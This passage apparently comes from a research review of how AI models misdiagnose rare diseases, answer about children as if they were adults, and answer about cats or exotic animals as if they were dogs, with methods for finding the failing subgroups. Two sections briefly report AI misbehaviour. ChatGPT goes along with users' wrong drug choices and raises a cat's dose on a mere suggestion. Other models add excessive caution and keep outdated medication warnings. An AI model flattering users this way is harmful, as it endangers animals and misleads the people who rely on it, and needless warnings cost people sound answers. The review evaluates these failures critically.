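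The researchers asked only for rare diseases, so the models could not have made the error of answering with a common disease instead. The study measures whether models can find the right rare disease among thousands, but it doesn't show whether they would have considered a rare disease at all. Models did have more trouble with atypical cases. When a model found the disease, the patient had many of the findings that reference works list for it. Patients whose disease was missed tended to have findings that were ambiguous or unusual for that disease.

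Presenting each patient as a list of about 128 findings, many of them possibly unrelated to the rare disease, probably lowered the scores a great deal. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested RareSeek-R1, a model they had trained for rare diseases, on both full records and such lists. It diagnosed 68.4% of 4,306 patients correctly from their full records, but only 19.2% from symptoms that software had extracted from the same records. The lists leave out evidence such as scans, genetic results, family history and how the patient responded to treatment.

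*Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of skin disease, has similar limits. It tested 22 open models that can read images on 6,354 cases from published reports. The best, MedGemma-27B, named the right disease in 26.1% of cases. A smaller version, MedGemma-4B, scored 13.0%, which the researchers contrast with the 71.8% that MedGemma had achieved on common skin conditions. That comparison overstates the effect of rarity because the earlier test had 79 possible answers, whereas the new one covers 2,101 conditions and supplies no list to choose from.

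These cases are also not all rare diseases. The two most frequent diagnoses are basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancers. Journals publish reports of common diseases when they look unusual, so the collection mixes rare diseases with atypical common ones. A model can misdiagnose an atypical common disease as a rarer one, which is the reverse of a majority-answer error.

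Liu and colleagues analysed 1,100 wrong answers and found 5,634 errors in the reasoning. The most common was misreading the image (26.9%), followed by logical inconsistency (18.5%) and false medical statements (18.3%). None of their ten error categories covers naming a common disease in place of the right one. The questions were deliberately written without any description of the skin, so a model that misread the image was unlikely to correct the mistake.

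### Good results on rare and difficult cases

Stronger models given fuller information do much better. On 283 patients from hospitals that had supplied none of its training data, RareSeek-R1 ranked the correct diagnosis first 71.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5, which had no special training for the task. The ordinary clinical notes used in this test resemble practice more closely than symptom lists or journal cases do. But notes on a patient with a confirmed diagnosis can include the test that confirmed it, which a doctor seeing the patient for the first time wouldn't have. Yang and colleagues describe the gains from DeepRare, a rival system of AI agents for rare diseases, as modest and dependent on accurate extraction of symptoms.

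*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much timing matters. It split each case into stages and gave the models only what a doctor would know at each stage. GPT-5 named the right rare disease first in 57.1% of cases when given the patient's age, sex and history, and in 81.0% when also given laboratory results and scans. The paper's system, also called RareLens, learns to combine the answers of several language models and raised these figures to 65.5% and 88.4%.

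HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study in *JAMA Network Open*, which found that models were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases a doctor should consider beforehand. The study tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 29 standard cases from a medical manual (*LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*). An incomplete list does most harm to patients with rare diseases, because a doctor who doesn't consider a disease won't order the test that would reveal it.

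Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which language models act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possibilities before committing to a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (Blanco, 2026) reports that there were 304 cases, that physicians without those materials scored 22%, and that the system ran mainly on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

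The newer comparison was fairer because the doctors could use references. In the 2025 version, described in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the system scored 85% and 21 doctors scored 20%, but the doctors couldn't use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues. The doctors in the newer version were still all generalists, and specialists would usually take over cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health and that a hospital study is planned.

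These results are strong evidence that leading models can diagnose at least some unusual diseases. They are weaker evidence about whether a model would mistake a rare disease for a common one in an ordinary clinic, because published cases differ from ordinary patients in several ways.

The base rate matters most. Journals choose cases that will surprise and instruct their readers, so rare diseases and odd presentations are far more common in journals than in ordinary practice. In the earlier base-rate example, a finding 50 times as common in people with the rare disease still left the common disease twice as likely. If a journal published equal numbers of cases of each, the same finding would make the rare disease 50 times as likely as the common one. A model that leans towards rare diseases will therefore do well on journal cases but would produce many false alarms elsewhere.

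The style of a journal case might make a model more likely to give an unusual diagnosis, much as models treated anything that resembled a riddle as a trick question. No one has tested this directly. It would explain how the same model could do well on famous hard cases and still miss a rare disease in a routine note.

Published cases are also written after the diagnosis is known, so they include the findings that led to it and leave out much of the irrelevant detail. Models may have trained on some of these cases too, and could then recall the diagnosis instead of working it out.

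Microsoft's second set of cases, from emergency departments, is closer to everyday medicine. MAI-DxO kept a large lead on these, scoring 80% to the physicians' 47%. Neither score shows how many of the system's errors were common diseases named in place of rarer ones.

### Rare diseases overlooked and rare diseases suspected wrongly

The *RareLens* study comes closest to measuring both kinds of mistake, because it includes patients without rare diseases. Its screening component estimates from a first visit alone whether a patient has any rare disease. In a test on 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without, the whole system flagged 78.4% of the rare cases. The study's 23 physicians, working without the system, flagged 36.9%, so they treated rare diseases as common ones more often than the system did.

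However, the system also raised more false alarms than the unaided physicians. The paper doesn't report the system's false-alarm rate among these 1,287 patients, but other figures put bounds on it. Overall accuracy was between 76.4% and 82.9% for the system alone, the physicians alone and the physicians using the system. Given that range and the number of rare cases each flagged, the system must have wrongly flagged between 15% and 24% of the patients without a rare disease, and the unaided physicians at most 8%.

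On a larger set of 31,505 cases, the screening component did better. It wrongly flagged 6.5% of the patients without rare diseases, and 82% of the patients it flagged had one. But about 27% of the patients in the full collection had a rare disease, compared with 3.5% to 5.9% of the general population, according to the paper. Among 10,000 patients of whom 500 have a rare disease, it would correctly flag about 390 and wrongly flag about 620, so 39% of those flagged would have a rare disease. At the higher false-alarm rates from the study with physicians, it would wrongly flag between 1,450 and 2,320, and one in five to seven flagged patients would have a rare disease.

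Even these estimates may be optimistic. The researchers took many of their rare cases from published case reports and other patients from hospital records. A model could partly tell the two groups apart by how the text is written, a clue it would not have in a clinic.

A mistaken flag is also less serious than a wrong diagnosis, since it only prompts a doctor to look further. Whether the extra flags are worthwhile depends on how much the follow-up costs and how much patients gain from an earlier diagnosis. *RareLens* reports that people with rare diseases wait an average of 4.7 years for a correct diagnosis. A screening tool that more than doubles the number caught at the first visit could therefore justify many unnecessary referrals.

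## Children answered as adults, cats and exotic animals as dogs

A group can be common in the world but rare in a model's training text. About three in ten people are under 18, yet medical research concentrates on adults. *PediatricsMQA* (Bahaj, Fadi and colleagues, 2025) cites research on conditions for which children carried nearly 60% of the disease burden, although only about 12% of drug trials focused on them. Dogs and cats show a similar imbalance. *PETQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,561 owners' questions about dogs and 3,266 about cats, collected from a popular Korean website. If training text is similarly unequal, models are likely to answer some questions about children as if they were adults, and some about cats as if they were dogs. Researchers have tested models on both groups but have rarely checked whether the wrong answers would have been right for an adult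 or a dog.

### How age changes the right answer

Doctors can't treat a child as a small adult. A resting heart rate of 140 beats per minute is normal for a newborn but would suggest a problem in an adult. Newborns' enzymes for attaching glucuronic acid to drugs are still immature, so newborns, like cats, have trouble doing this. In the 1950s, the antibiotic chloramphenicol killed newborns at doses per kilogram that older patients could tolerate. The safe dose per kilogram changes with age, so scaling the dose to a newborn's weight was not enough.

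Patterns of disease also change with age. In *TEDDY*, a paper on forecasting children's diagnoses, Neeley, Yao and colleagues (2026) note that sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) looks very different in a premature newborn than in a teenager. Some conditions, such as the complications of premature birth, have no adult counterpart. Others, such as asthma and epilepsy, cluster in childhood, and adult records don't fully show how they begin. Neeley and colleagues argue that training on adults gives a model the wrong starting assumptions about both kinds of condition.

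Favouring the common diagnosis is sound only when the base rates come from similar patients. Wheezing in a two-year-old often comes from a viral infection, while in a 70-year-old smoker chronic lung disease is more likely. A model that applied adult base rates to the toddler could reason correctly from them and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

### Exam questions from before birth to adolescence

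PediatricsMQA contains 3,417 multiple-choice text questions on 131 topics, drawn from textbooks, question banks and exams. Bahaj and colleagues divided the questions into seven stages of development and tested seven models from 2025 or earlier, telling them to answer without showing any reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the three strongest models and the average for all seven.

| Stage | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 4 Scout | Average of seven models |
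|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before birth | 77.2% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 57.3% |
| Newborn (up to 4 weeks) | 68.5% | 65.1% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Infant (1 month to 1 year) | 70.0% | 69.9% | 64.1% | 53.8% |
| Toddler (1 to 3 years) | 66.2% | 70.7% | 57.9% | 52.8% |
| Preschool (3 to 5 years) | 70.9% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| School age (6 to 12 years) | 75.0% | 70.7% | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Adolescent (13 to 18 years) | 78.0% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 58.2% |

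The paper's abstract reports "dramatic performance drops in younger cohorts", but its discussion reports no clear trend with age for most models. The results seem to fall between these two descriptions. Six of the seven models did better on adolescents than on newborns, the three strongest by 8 to 10 percentage points. Models that gave children adult answers would produce a pattern like this, since adolescents resemble adults most. Such models would also do badly on questions about the period before birth. Accuracy there was nearly as high as for adolescents, though some of those questions concern pregnant women, who are usually adults.

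The difficulty of the questions could also explain this pattern. Several of the lowest-scoring topics mainly affect the youngest patients, such as intestinal atresia, in which a baby is born with a blocked or missing section of bowel. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick each answered only 41% of the questions on atresia correctly. Adults don't present with this condition as newborns do, so the models often have no adult answer to give by mistake. They probably haven't learned enough about a specialised branch of surgery.

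PediatricsMQA has no matching questions about adults, so the nearest comparison is with MedQA and MedMCQA, two general collections of medical exam questions. All seven models scored lower on PediatricsMQA than on either collection, with a gap of 2 to 11 points for MedQA. But they also scored 2 to 6 points lower on PediatricsMQA than on the smaller set of paediatric questions it expands, so the choice of questions can shift scores by several points even when all the patients are children. The general collections also include some questions about children, which makes the comparison even less clear.

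The benchmark may also have too few questions about drugs, where an adult answer would do the most harm. Every model scored either 0% or 100% in its pharmacology category, which suggests the category has only one question. Other categories may include questions about drugs, but the paper doesn't report those results separately.

A second part of PediatricsMQA has 2,067 questions about medical images, and on these the age pattern is reversed. Three of the four models tested did better on newborns than on adolescents, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 21 points. Giving adult answers can't easily explain this result, because adolescents resemble adults more than newborns do. The age groups probably contain different kinds of images, some much harder than others.

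Some of the image questions couldn't have revealed whether a model was answering children as adults. Bahaj and colleagues wrote them from photographs of skin marks on patients under 18, with seven possible diagnoses, including basal cell carcinoma, a cancer that mostly affects older adults. But the question templates never mention the patient's age, so a model that chose this cancer wouldn't have known the patient was a child unless it could guess the age from the skin.

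Three of the same researchers had earlier studied the benchmarks rather than the models. *What About the Children?*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that existing medical question sets underrepresent children. A high medical score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles children.

### Near-perfect scores on paediatric board questions

Other models have done far better on a different set of questions about children. *Performance of DeepSeek and GPT Models on Pediatric Board Preparation Questions* (Mansoor, Ibrahim and Hamide, 2025) tested models on 266 multiple-choice questions that American paediatricians use to prepare for their certification exam. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.1% correctly, ChatGPT-4.5 96.6% and ChatGPT-4 82.7%. The paper compares these scores with the exam's pass rate of 80 to 89%, but that is the share of candidates who pass, not the share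 of questions they answer correctly. The questions come from a subscription service, so the models are less likely to have trained on them word for word, though they may have seen similar ones.

DeepSeek-R1 made only five mistakes, all on metabolic disorders or rare genetic syndromes. ChatGPT-4 made 46, including ten on drug doses and nine on children's growth, two subjects where knowledge of adults could easily mislead a model. On those subjects, ChatGPT-4.5 made three mistakes in total and DeepSeek-R1 made none. If adult norms caused some of ChatGPT-4's errors, the newer models had largely overcome the problem on questions like these. But Mansoor and colleagues sorted the errors by subject and didn't report which options the models chose, so adult norms are only a possible cause.

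The multiple-choice format probably helped, because a model only had to recognise the right answer for a child among the options. Producing that answer unprompted could be much harder, as with Jullien and colleagues' metformin warning.

### Calculating a dose and choosing the right rule

Models have also done well at calculating doses for children. In the summer of 2024, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues gave nine calculation questions to three models and 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards (*Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, 2025). ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.0 made no errors. The nurses averaged 93%, and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 66%.

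Questions of this type usually supply the rule. In one such question, a doctor might prescribe 15 mg/kg for a child who weighs 12 kg, using a syrup that contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. The child needs 180 mg, which is 7.5 ml of syrup. The question includes everything needed for the answer, so a model could get it right without knowing anything about children.

A majority-answer error would come before the arithmetic, when the model chooses the dosing rule. Suppose the daily dose of some drug is 50 mg/kg for older children but 25 mg/kg for newborns, who clear it more slowly. Asked about a 3 kg newborn, a model might apply the older child's rule and recommend 150 mg. Its multiplication would be correct, but the baby would get twice the proper dose of 75 mg, which could be dangerous.

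Nine questions are too few to rule out a fairly high error rate, even as a test of arithmetic. A model that gets 28% of these questions wrong would have about a 5% chance of answering nine in a row correctly. The result shows that two models from 2024 could do these sums at least as well as experienced nurses, an ability that is useful if a doctor has already chosen the right rule.

### Why cats scored higher than dogs

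Treatments can differ as much between species as between ages. Permethrin, an ingredient in many flea treatments for dogs, can kill a cat. Oral amoxicillin is a routine antibiotic for dogs, but it can kill guinea pigs by disrupting their gut bacteria. Vets call guinea pigs *exotics*, a loose category that also includes parrots, tortoises and ferrets. Exotics differ from one another at least as much as they differ from dogs, so each species has its own exceptions to learn.

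Given the imbalance in training text, models should do best on dogs, worse on cats and worst on exotics. Alonso Sousa and colleagues (2025) partly tested this prediction in *Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations*. In January and February 2025, they gave nine models 250 questions from the final qualifying exam of a veterinary degree in Hong Kong. ChatGPT 4.5 answered 90.8% correctly, OpenAI's o1 Pro 90.4% and Kimi 1.5, the weakest, 64.8%.

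For each group of animals, the researchers reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the answer key that allows for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each question had five options, so chance agreement was about 20%, and a score of 90.8% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.89. Across the nine models, agreement was highest for cats and for farm animals other than cattle, such as sheep and pigs, lower for cattle and horses, and lowest for dogs and exotic animals. The result for exotics fits the prediction, but the results for dogs and cats contradict it.

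One possible reason is that the dog questions were harder. Instructors had estimated the difficulty of every question, and difficulty had a very large effect. All nine models had perfect agreement on the easy questions, but on the hard ones kappa ranged from 0.33 for Kimi 1.5 to 0.71 for o1 Pro. ChatGPT 4.5 had a kappa of 0.93 on medium questions and 0.69 on hard ones. If 10% of the cat questions and 40% of the dog questions were hard and the rest medium, its kappa would be roughly 0.91 for cats and 0.83 for dogs, even if it did equally well on both species at each level of difficulty. Examiners may well ask harder questions about dogs if students study them in more depth, but the paper doesn't report difficulty by species.

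Chance and faulty questions could also have changed the order. With 250 questions spread over six groups of animals, the average group has about 42. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, its score on 40 questions will often be five points too high or too low. All nine models got the same six questions wrong, and 21 questions were each missed by more than half of the models. The researchers reviewed the missed questions and found that several were badly written. In a group of 40, each such question could lower every model's score by 2.5 points.

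Dogs may sometimes be the lookalike case. Alonso Sousa and colleagues point out that training data contains far more about human health than about veterinary medicine, so the majority case for a question about a dog could be a person. A model that treated dogs as people would make dangerous mistakes about them while doing well in human medicine. For example, xylitol, a sweetener that is safe for people, can kill a dog. The model would presumably make similar mistakes about cats, so this doesn't explain why cats scored higher.

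### Tests that combine cats and dogs

PETQA looks better suited to comparing cats with dogs, because it uses real owners' questions and asks for full answers rather than multiple-choice ones. Its test set has 1,672 text questions about dogs and 328 about cats, plus 1,650 questions with images about dogs and 350 about cats. Kim and colleagues put these to 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the replies with answers from verified vets. They report results by type of question but not by species, even in the appendices.

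Poor performance on cats would barely lower the overall averages, because cats make up only 16% of the text questions. If accuracy were ten points lower for cats than for dogs, the average would be 1.6 points below the accuracy for dogs alone.

PETQA's scoring could also overlook a dangerous answer. For the factuality score, a language model splits each reply into separate facts. It then measures how many of them the vet's answer supports and how many of the vet's facts the reply covers. GPT-4.1 had the highest score on text questions, 0.569 out of 1. If a reply to a cat's owner contains ten facts and one is the dog's dose, that dose lowers the share of supported facts by only a tenth, the same as a harmless slip would. A separate helpfulness score doesn't use the vet's answer at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.92 out of 5 for helpfulness and only 0.550 for factuality, so a reply can look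 excellent and still differ considerably from what the vet wrote. (The vets' answers aren't a perfect standard either. An expert who checked 100 question-and-answer pairs judged 85 of them correct.)

Other veterinary tests give even less detail about species. *VisTW* (Tam, Pai and colleagues, 2025), which Kim and colleagues cite as an existing veterinary benchmark, is a general test of questions with images, mostly from Taiwanese exams. Only 150 of its 3,795 multiple-choice questions concern veterinary medicine, and its main results are averages over 21 subjects, from accounting to navigation.

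*Assessing the performance of large language models* (Okur, Akçora and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the records of 225 cats and dogs from a Turkish veterinary hospital. The models rated each animal's risk under anaesthesia on a five-point scale, from healthy to close to death, and proposed an anaesthetic plan. ChatGPT-5 matched the hospital's rating in 53.3% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 46.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30.7%. Two specialists judged ChatGPT-5's plans the most adequate.

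These headline figures combine cats and dogs. The most frequent errors involved healthy animals, whose risk the models tended to overrate. Other researchers found similar excessive caution in medication-safety questions, where models kept warnings that no longer applied. This pattern doesn't suggest that the models were treating cats as dogs. The anaesthetic plans would be a better place to look for that error, because drug choice and dose depend on the species.

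### Five published mistakes by ChatGPT

The most direct examples come from Plumb's (2026), a company that sells a drug reference for vets and so has a commercial reason to publish them. In April 2026 it posted five answers from an unnamed version of ChatGPT that conflicted with its own. It doesn't say how many other questions it tried or how many ChatGPT answered well, so the examples can't be used to calculate an error rate. But they do show what the model got wrong, which most of the larger studies leave out.

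When asked for a dose of prednisone, a steroid, for a cat with a flea allergy, ChatGPT supplied one. Prednisone works only after the body converts it to prednisolone. Dogs do this well, but according to Plumb's, cats don't reliably absorb or convert the drug, so vets should give them prednisolone directly. This is a plausible majority-answer error, because a dose of prednisone would have been suitable for a dog. ChatGPT also gave a dose of paracetamol for a cat, although Plumb's doesn't report the dose.

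But in both cases, the question had named the wrong drug. ChatGPT may have gone along with what looked like the user's decision, as models often do when a question contains a false assumption. Asking which steroid to give the cat would have separated the two explanations. Plumb's also didn't report asking whether cats can convert prednisone, so it isn't clear whether the model lacked the fact or failed to use it.

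The example with an exotic animal is harder to classify. For sedating a ferret, ChatGPT suggested 5 to 20 micrograms per kilogram of dexmedetomidine and 5 to 10 mg/kg of ketamine, whereas Plumb's recommends 40 to 100 micrograms per kilogram and 3 mg/kg. By that reference, ChatGPT's dexmedetomidine dose was too low and its ketamine dose too high. Calling this a majority-answer error would require evidence that the suggested doses suit a dog or a cat, and Plumb's doesn't make that comparison. The model could also have made up the numbers or taken them from a different ferret protocol.

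The other two mistakes have little to do with confusing species. ChatGPT calculated a cat's dose of theophylline, a drug for breathing problems, without asking about the formulation or whether the cat was overweight. It also raised a cat's dose of cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, when the questioner merely suggested that it should be higher.

### Why accuracy by group isn't enough

A model could ignore species altogether and still do well on an exam about cats, because cats and dogs need the same treatment for many conditions. Suppose that a model reads every "cat" as "dog" and gets the cat question wrong whenever the right answers differ. Then

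accuracy on cats = share of cat questions with the same answer as for dogs × accuracy on those questions

If 90% of the cat questions have the same answer as for dogs, and the model gets 95% of those right and all the others wrong, it scores 85.5% on cats. If the exam's dog questions were harder, it could score higher on cats than on dogs. A high average can therefore hide repeated failures on the few questions where the answer for cats differs, so the high agreement on cats in the Hong Kong exam is compatible with the prednisone mistake.

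A low score is just as ambiguous. A model might get 30 of 100 questions about rabbits wrong because they are hard and it would also miss them for dogs. It might know little about rabbits and choose almost at random, or it might confidently give the dog's answer every time. Its accuracy is 70% in each case, but the remedies would differ.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the wrong answers were. The table shows what each study reports.

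| Study | Groups covered | What it reports about wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bahaj and colleagues | Seven stages of childhood, no matched adults | How many, by age and topic |
| Mansoor and colleagues | Children only | How many, by subject |
| Levin and colleagues | Children only | Overall score |
| Alonso Sousa and colleagues | Six groups of animals | How common, by species, difficulty and subject |
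| Kim and colleagues (PETQA) | Dogs and cats combined | Scores, plus a few full replies, all about dogs |
| Okur and colleagues | Dogs and cats combined | Whether the model rated healthy animals' risk too high |
| Plumb's | Single questions about cats and a ferret | What ChatGPT answered |

None of these studies documents a model giving a child the answer that is right for an adult. For animals, the only direct evidence is two or three replies selected by a competitor of ChatGPT. That is far too little to estimate how often the error happens, but the lack of evidence doesn't show that the error is rare, because the larger studies didn't test for it.

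Much of the missing evidence may already exist. Alonso Sousa and colleagues recorded which of the five options each model chose, so they could check whether the wrong choices would have been right for another species. Kim and colleagues have released their questions for research, so anyone could put the 328 text questions about cats to a current model and ask a vet which of its wrong answers would have been right for a dog.

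## How to find the error

Suppose that a test for a veterinary chatbot has 990 questions about dogs and 10 about cats. Model A's true accuracy is 99% on dogs and 40% on cats, and model B's is 97% and 85%. Their expected scores on the whole test are

A: 0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 40% = 98.4%

B: 0.99 × 97% + 0.01 × 85% = 96.9%

Anyone comparing these totals would choose model A, which gets most of the cat questions wrong.

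Worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest score on any group, avoids this problem. By this measure, model A scores 40% and model B 85%. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a real X-ray model that caught 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by type, which showed that the model had caught only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 that ran through the neck of the thigh bone.

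### How many questions a group needs

Small groups give imprecise scores. A model that answers 24 of 30 cat questions correctly scores 80%, but its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from about 63% to 90%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. With 300 questions and the same score, the range narrows to 75% to 84%. With ten questions and four right answers, the range is 17% to 69%, so the test described above could barely measure model A's weakness on cats.

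Reporting the lowest of many scores adds another distortion. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 species, and the test has 30 questions about each. The lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 67% by chance. A tester who finds a weak group this way should write new questions about it and retest the model before trusting the figure.

### Building a paired test

To find out whether a low score on cats comes from giving the dog's answer, testers need a paired test. The studies of puzzles and patients suggest the following procedure:

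1. Choose an exception that a specialist or a reference work confirms, preferably one where the distinguishing detail settles the answer. "Cat" does this for paracetamol, but the previous blood clot in MedEinst's example did not.
2. Write the majority version so that everything in it would fit the lookalike too. A 4 kg animal could be a dog or a cat, but an animal that barks could not. Then change only the distinguishing detail.
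3. Write a control version that changes something irrelevant, such as the dog's name. If the model's answer often changes here as well, some of the differences between dogs and cats are also random variation.
4. Put each version to the model several times, always in a new conversation, and ask for a full answer. A list of options would let the model recognise an exception that it wouldn't have recalled.
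5. Ask about the exception separately, in more than one wording, to check whether the model knows it.
6. Record each answer as right, the majority's answer or another wrong answer, and note when the model asks for more information.

The collection should also include pairs with the same right answer. Otherwise a model could score well by treating every cat as an exception, even if that meant withholding drugs that are safe for both animals.

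The table shows invented results for 100 pairs. The model answered the dog version correctly in 90 of them, and the table sorts those 90 by the model's answer to the cat version.

| | Right for the cat | Dog's answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states the exception when asked | 56 | 16 | 2 |
| Model doesn't state it | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The trap rate, the measure MedEinst uses, is 24 out of 90, or 27%. In 16 of those 24 pairs, the model had learned the exception but failed to use it. In the other eight, it may never have learned the exception, or it may have failed to recall it.

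The number of pairs limits what a good result can show. A model that makes this error on 10% of pairs has about a 4% chance of completing 30 pairs without an error. If some exceptions are more dangerous than others, as a fatal dose is more dangerous than a useless one, testers also need enough pairs of the dangerous kind to measure them separately.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

A paired test covers only the exceptions its designer thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may do badly. They describe three ways to look for these subsets. Specialists can label every subtype in advance, as the radiologist did for hip fractures. A reviewer can look for a pattern in the model's errors. A program can also search for groups with high error rates.

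Reading the errors revealed the problem in a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors were already treating, although a missed diagnosis is most dangerous for untreated patients.

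Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tried to find the same group automatically. They clustered the X-rays by the model's internal vectors and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing them would probably have spotted the difference. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where the two clusters contained nearly equal shares of the subtypes the researchers were looking for.

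*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering a network's vectors can miss a failing group. Training encourages the network to discard variation that doesn't help with its task, so the vectors may lack the detail that defines the group. This could be a particular problem for majority-answer errors. If a model's vectors for "dose for a cat" and "dose for a dog" are nearly the same, that similarity may both cause the error and prevent clustering from finding it.

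*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large comparison of automatic methods. It used 1,235 test settings built from photographs, medical images and brain recordings, each with a model known to do badly on a particular group. Some groups were rare, making up 1 to 10% of their class. Others involved a misleading clue, like the chest drain, or wrong labels in the training data. The researchers checked whether the ten most typical examples of a discovered group belonged to the known one.

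Domino used a separate model to represent images and text as vectors in a shared space, and grouped examples by both their content and the errors made on them. Every setting contained a group to find, but Domino found only 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

### Searching a language model's errors

Errors are harder to find in chatbots than in classifiers because a chatbot's answers are free text instead of a fixed set of labels. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which two language models differ, notes that earlier work mostly covered image classification and a few narrow language tasks.

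*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups test questions by the skill they require. A language model describes the skill behind each question, and a program arranges the descriptions in a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones. The program then looks for branches where the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen level. On a mathematics benchmark, for example, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

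To compare EvalTree with two earlier methods, the researchers simulated test results with ten known weaknesses. They scored each method by how well the questions covered by its list of weaknesses overlapped with those covered by the true list. EvalTree scored higher than both earlier methods at most list lengths. This score isn't comparable with Domino's 36% because it measures overlap in questions, not how many of the ten weaknesses the method found.

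EvalTree might still miss a weakness on cat questions, because it instructs the language model to describe the skill without mentioning the question's specific content. Questions about doses for dogs and cats could then both be described as "calculating a drug dose for a small animal", and the results on the few cat questions would again be averaged with the dog results.

Grouping questions by the model's behaviour is more promising for lookalikes, which share nearly all their wording with the majority case. *ProbeLLM* (2026) adds a description of how each wrong answer differs from the right one before forming groups. In principle, this could group a cat given a dog's dose with a child given an adult's. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by which models fail on them, and found that this pattern revealed more about the type of failure than the task's text did. But its groups overlapped heavily,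 scoring 0.119 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, so someone would still have to check what the members of each group had in common.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) involve a person in the search for errors. They begin with GPT-5's wrong answer that Montreal is further north than London. The model may associate cold places with the north, and a search could propose similar questions for a person to confirm or reject. The model also wrongly answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south.

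The experiment used online comments and the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. With labels for only 250 of 12,504 comments, a program predicted whether a comment belonged to one group with 85.8% accuracy. The researchers had defined the group in advance, so the result shows only how few labels a program needs to recognize a known group. Accuracy also overstates performance on rare groups. If 10% of comments belong to a group, a program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time.

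A search through many groups will also find some that seem to have high error rates only by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces a check for this, called JANUS. An auditor first lists yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long. On one half of the questions, JANUS compares the error rates with and without each property, then shuffles the yes-or-no labels many times to measure how large a difference chance can produce. It confirms a property only if the difference stands out from the shuffled ones and reappears in the other half, in the same direction and by at least ten percentage points.

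The researchers tried JANUS on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in linked tables. They made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one, and the model got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five reflected the extra lookups. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks. Standard statistical tests also confirmed none on the benchmarks, and they confirmed two to six patterns on the table questions, depending on the test and its threshold. Two of these tests confirmed the same six as JANUS, so its shuffled labels showed no advantage over the best standard methods.

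Finding no confirmed patterns is weak evidence that a model has no failing groups. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a real gap of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to reach 36 to 47 points before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of simulations. Each simulated group contained half the questions, so a gap in a much smaller group of rare lookalikes would be even harder to detect. In one benchmark sample, Repantis and colleagues had to exclude a property because only nine questions lacked it. Ten cat questions in a test of a thousand would have the same problem.

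Language models can also search for these errors. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted a flaw in each of 24 programs that predict patients' outcomes, and some of the flaws affected only a subgroup. A language model that could only submit queries and read the predictions found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It missed one flaw, the smallest reversal of a risk factor, all three times. An ordinary script found all 24, but it needed a list of established risk factors to find the reversed ones. Testers may therefore need only a script to check exceptions that experts have already listed. A language model could be more useful for suggesting unlisted exceptions, although this study didn't test that.

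### Masking a word to see whether it matters

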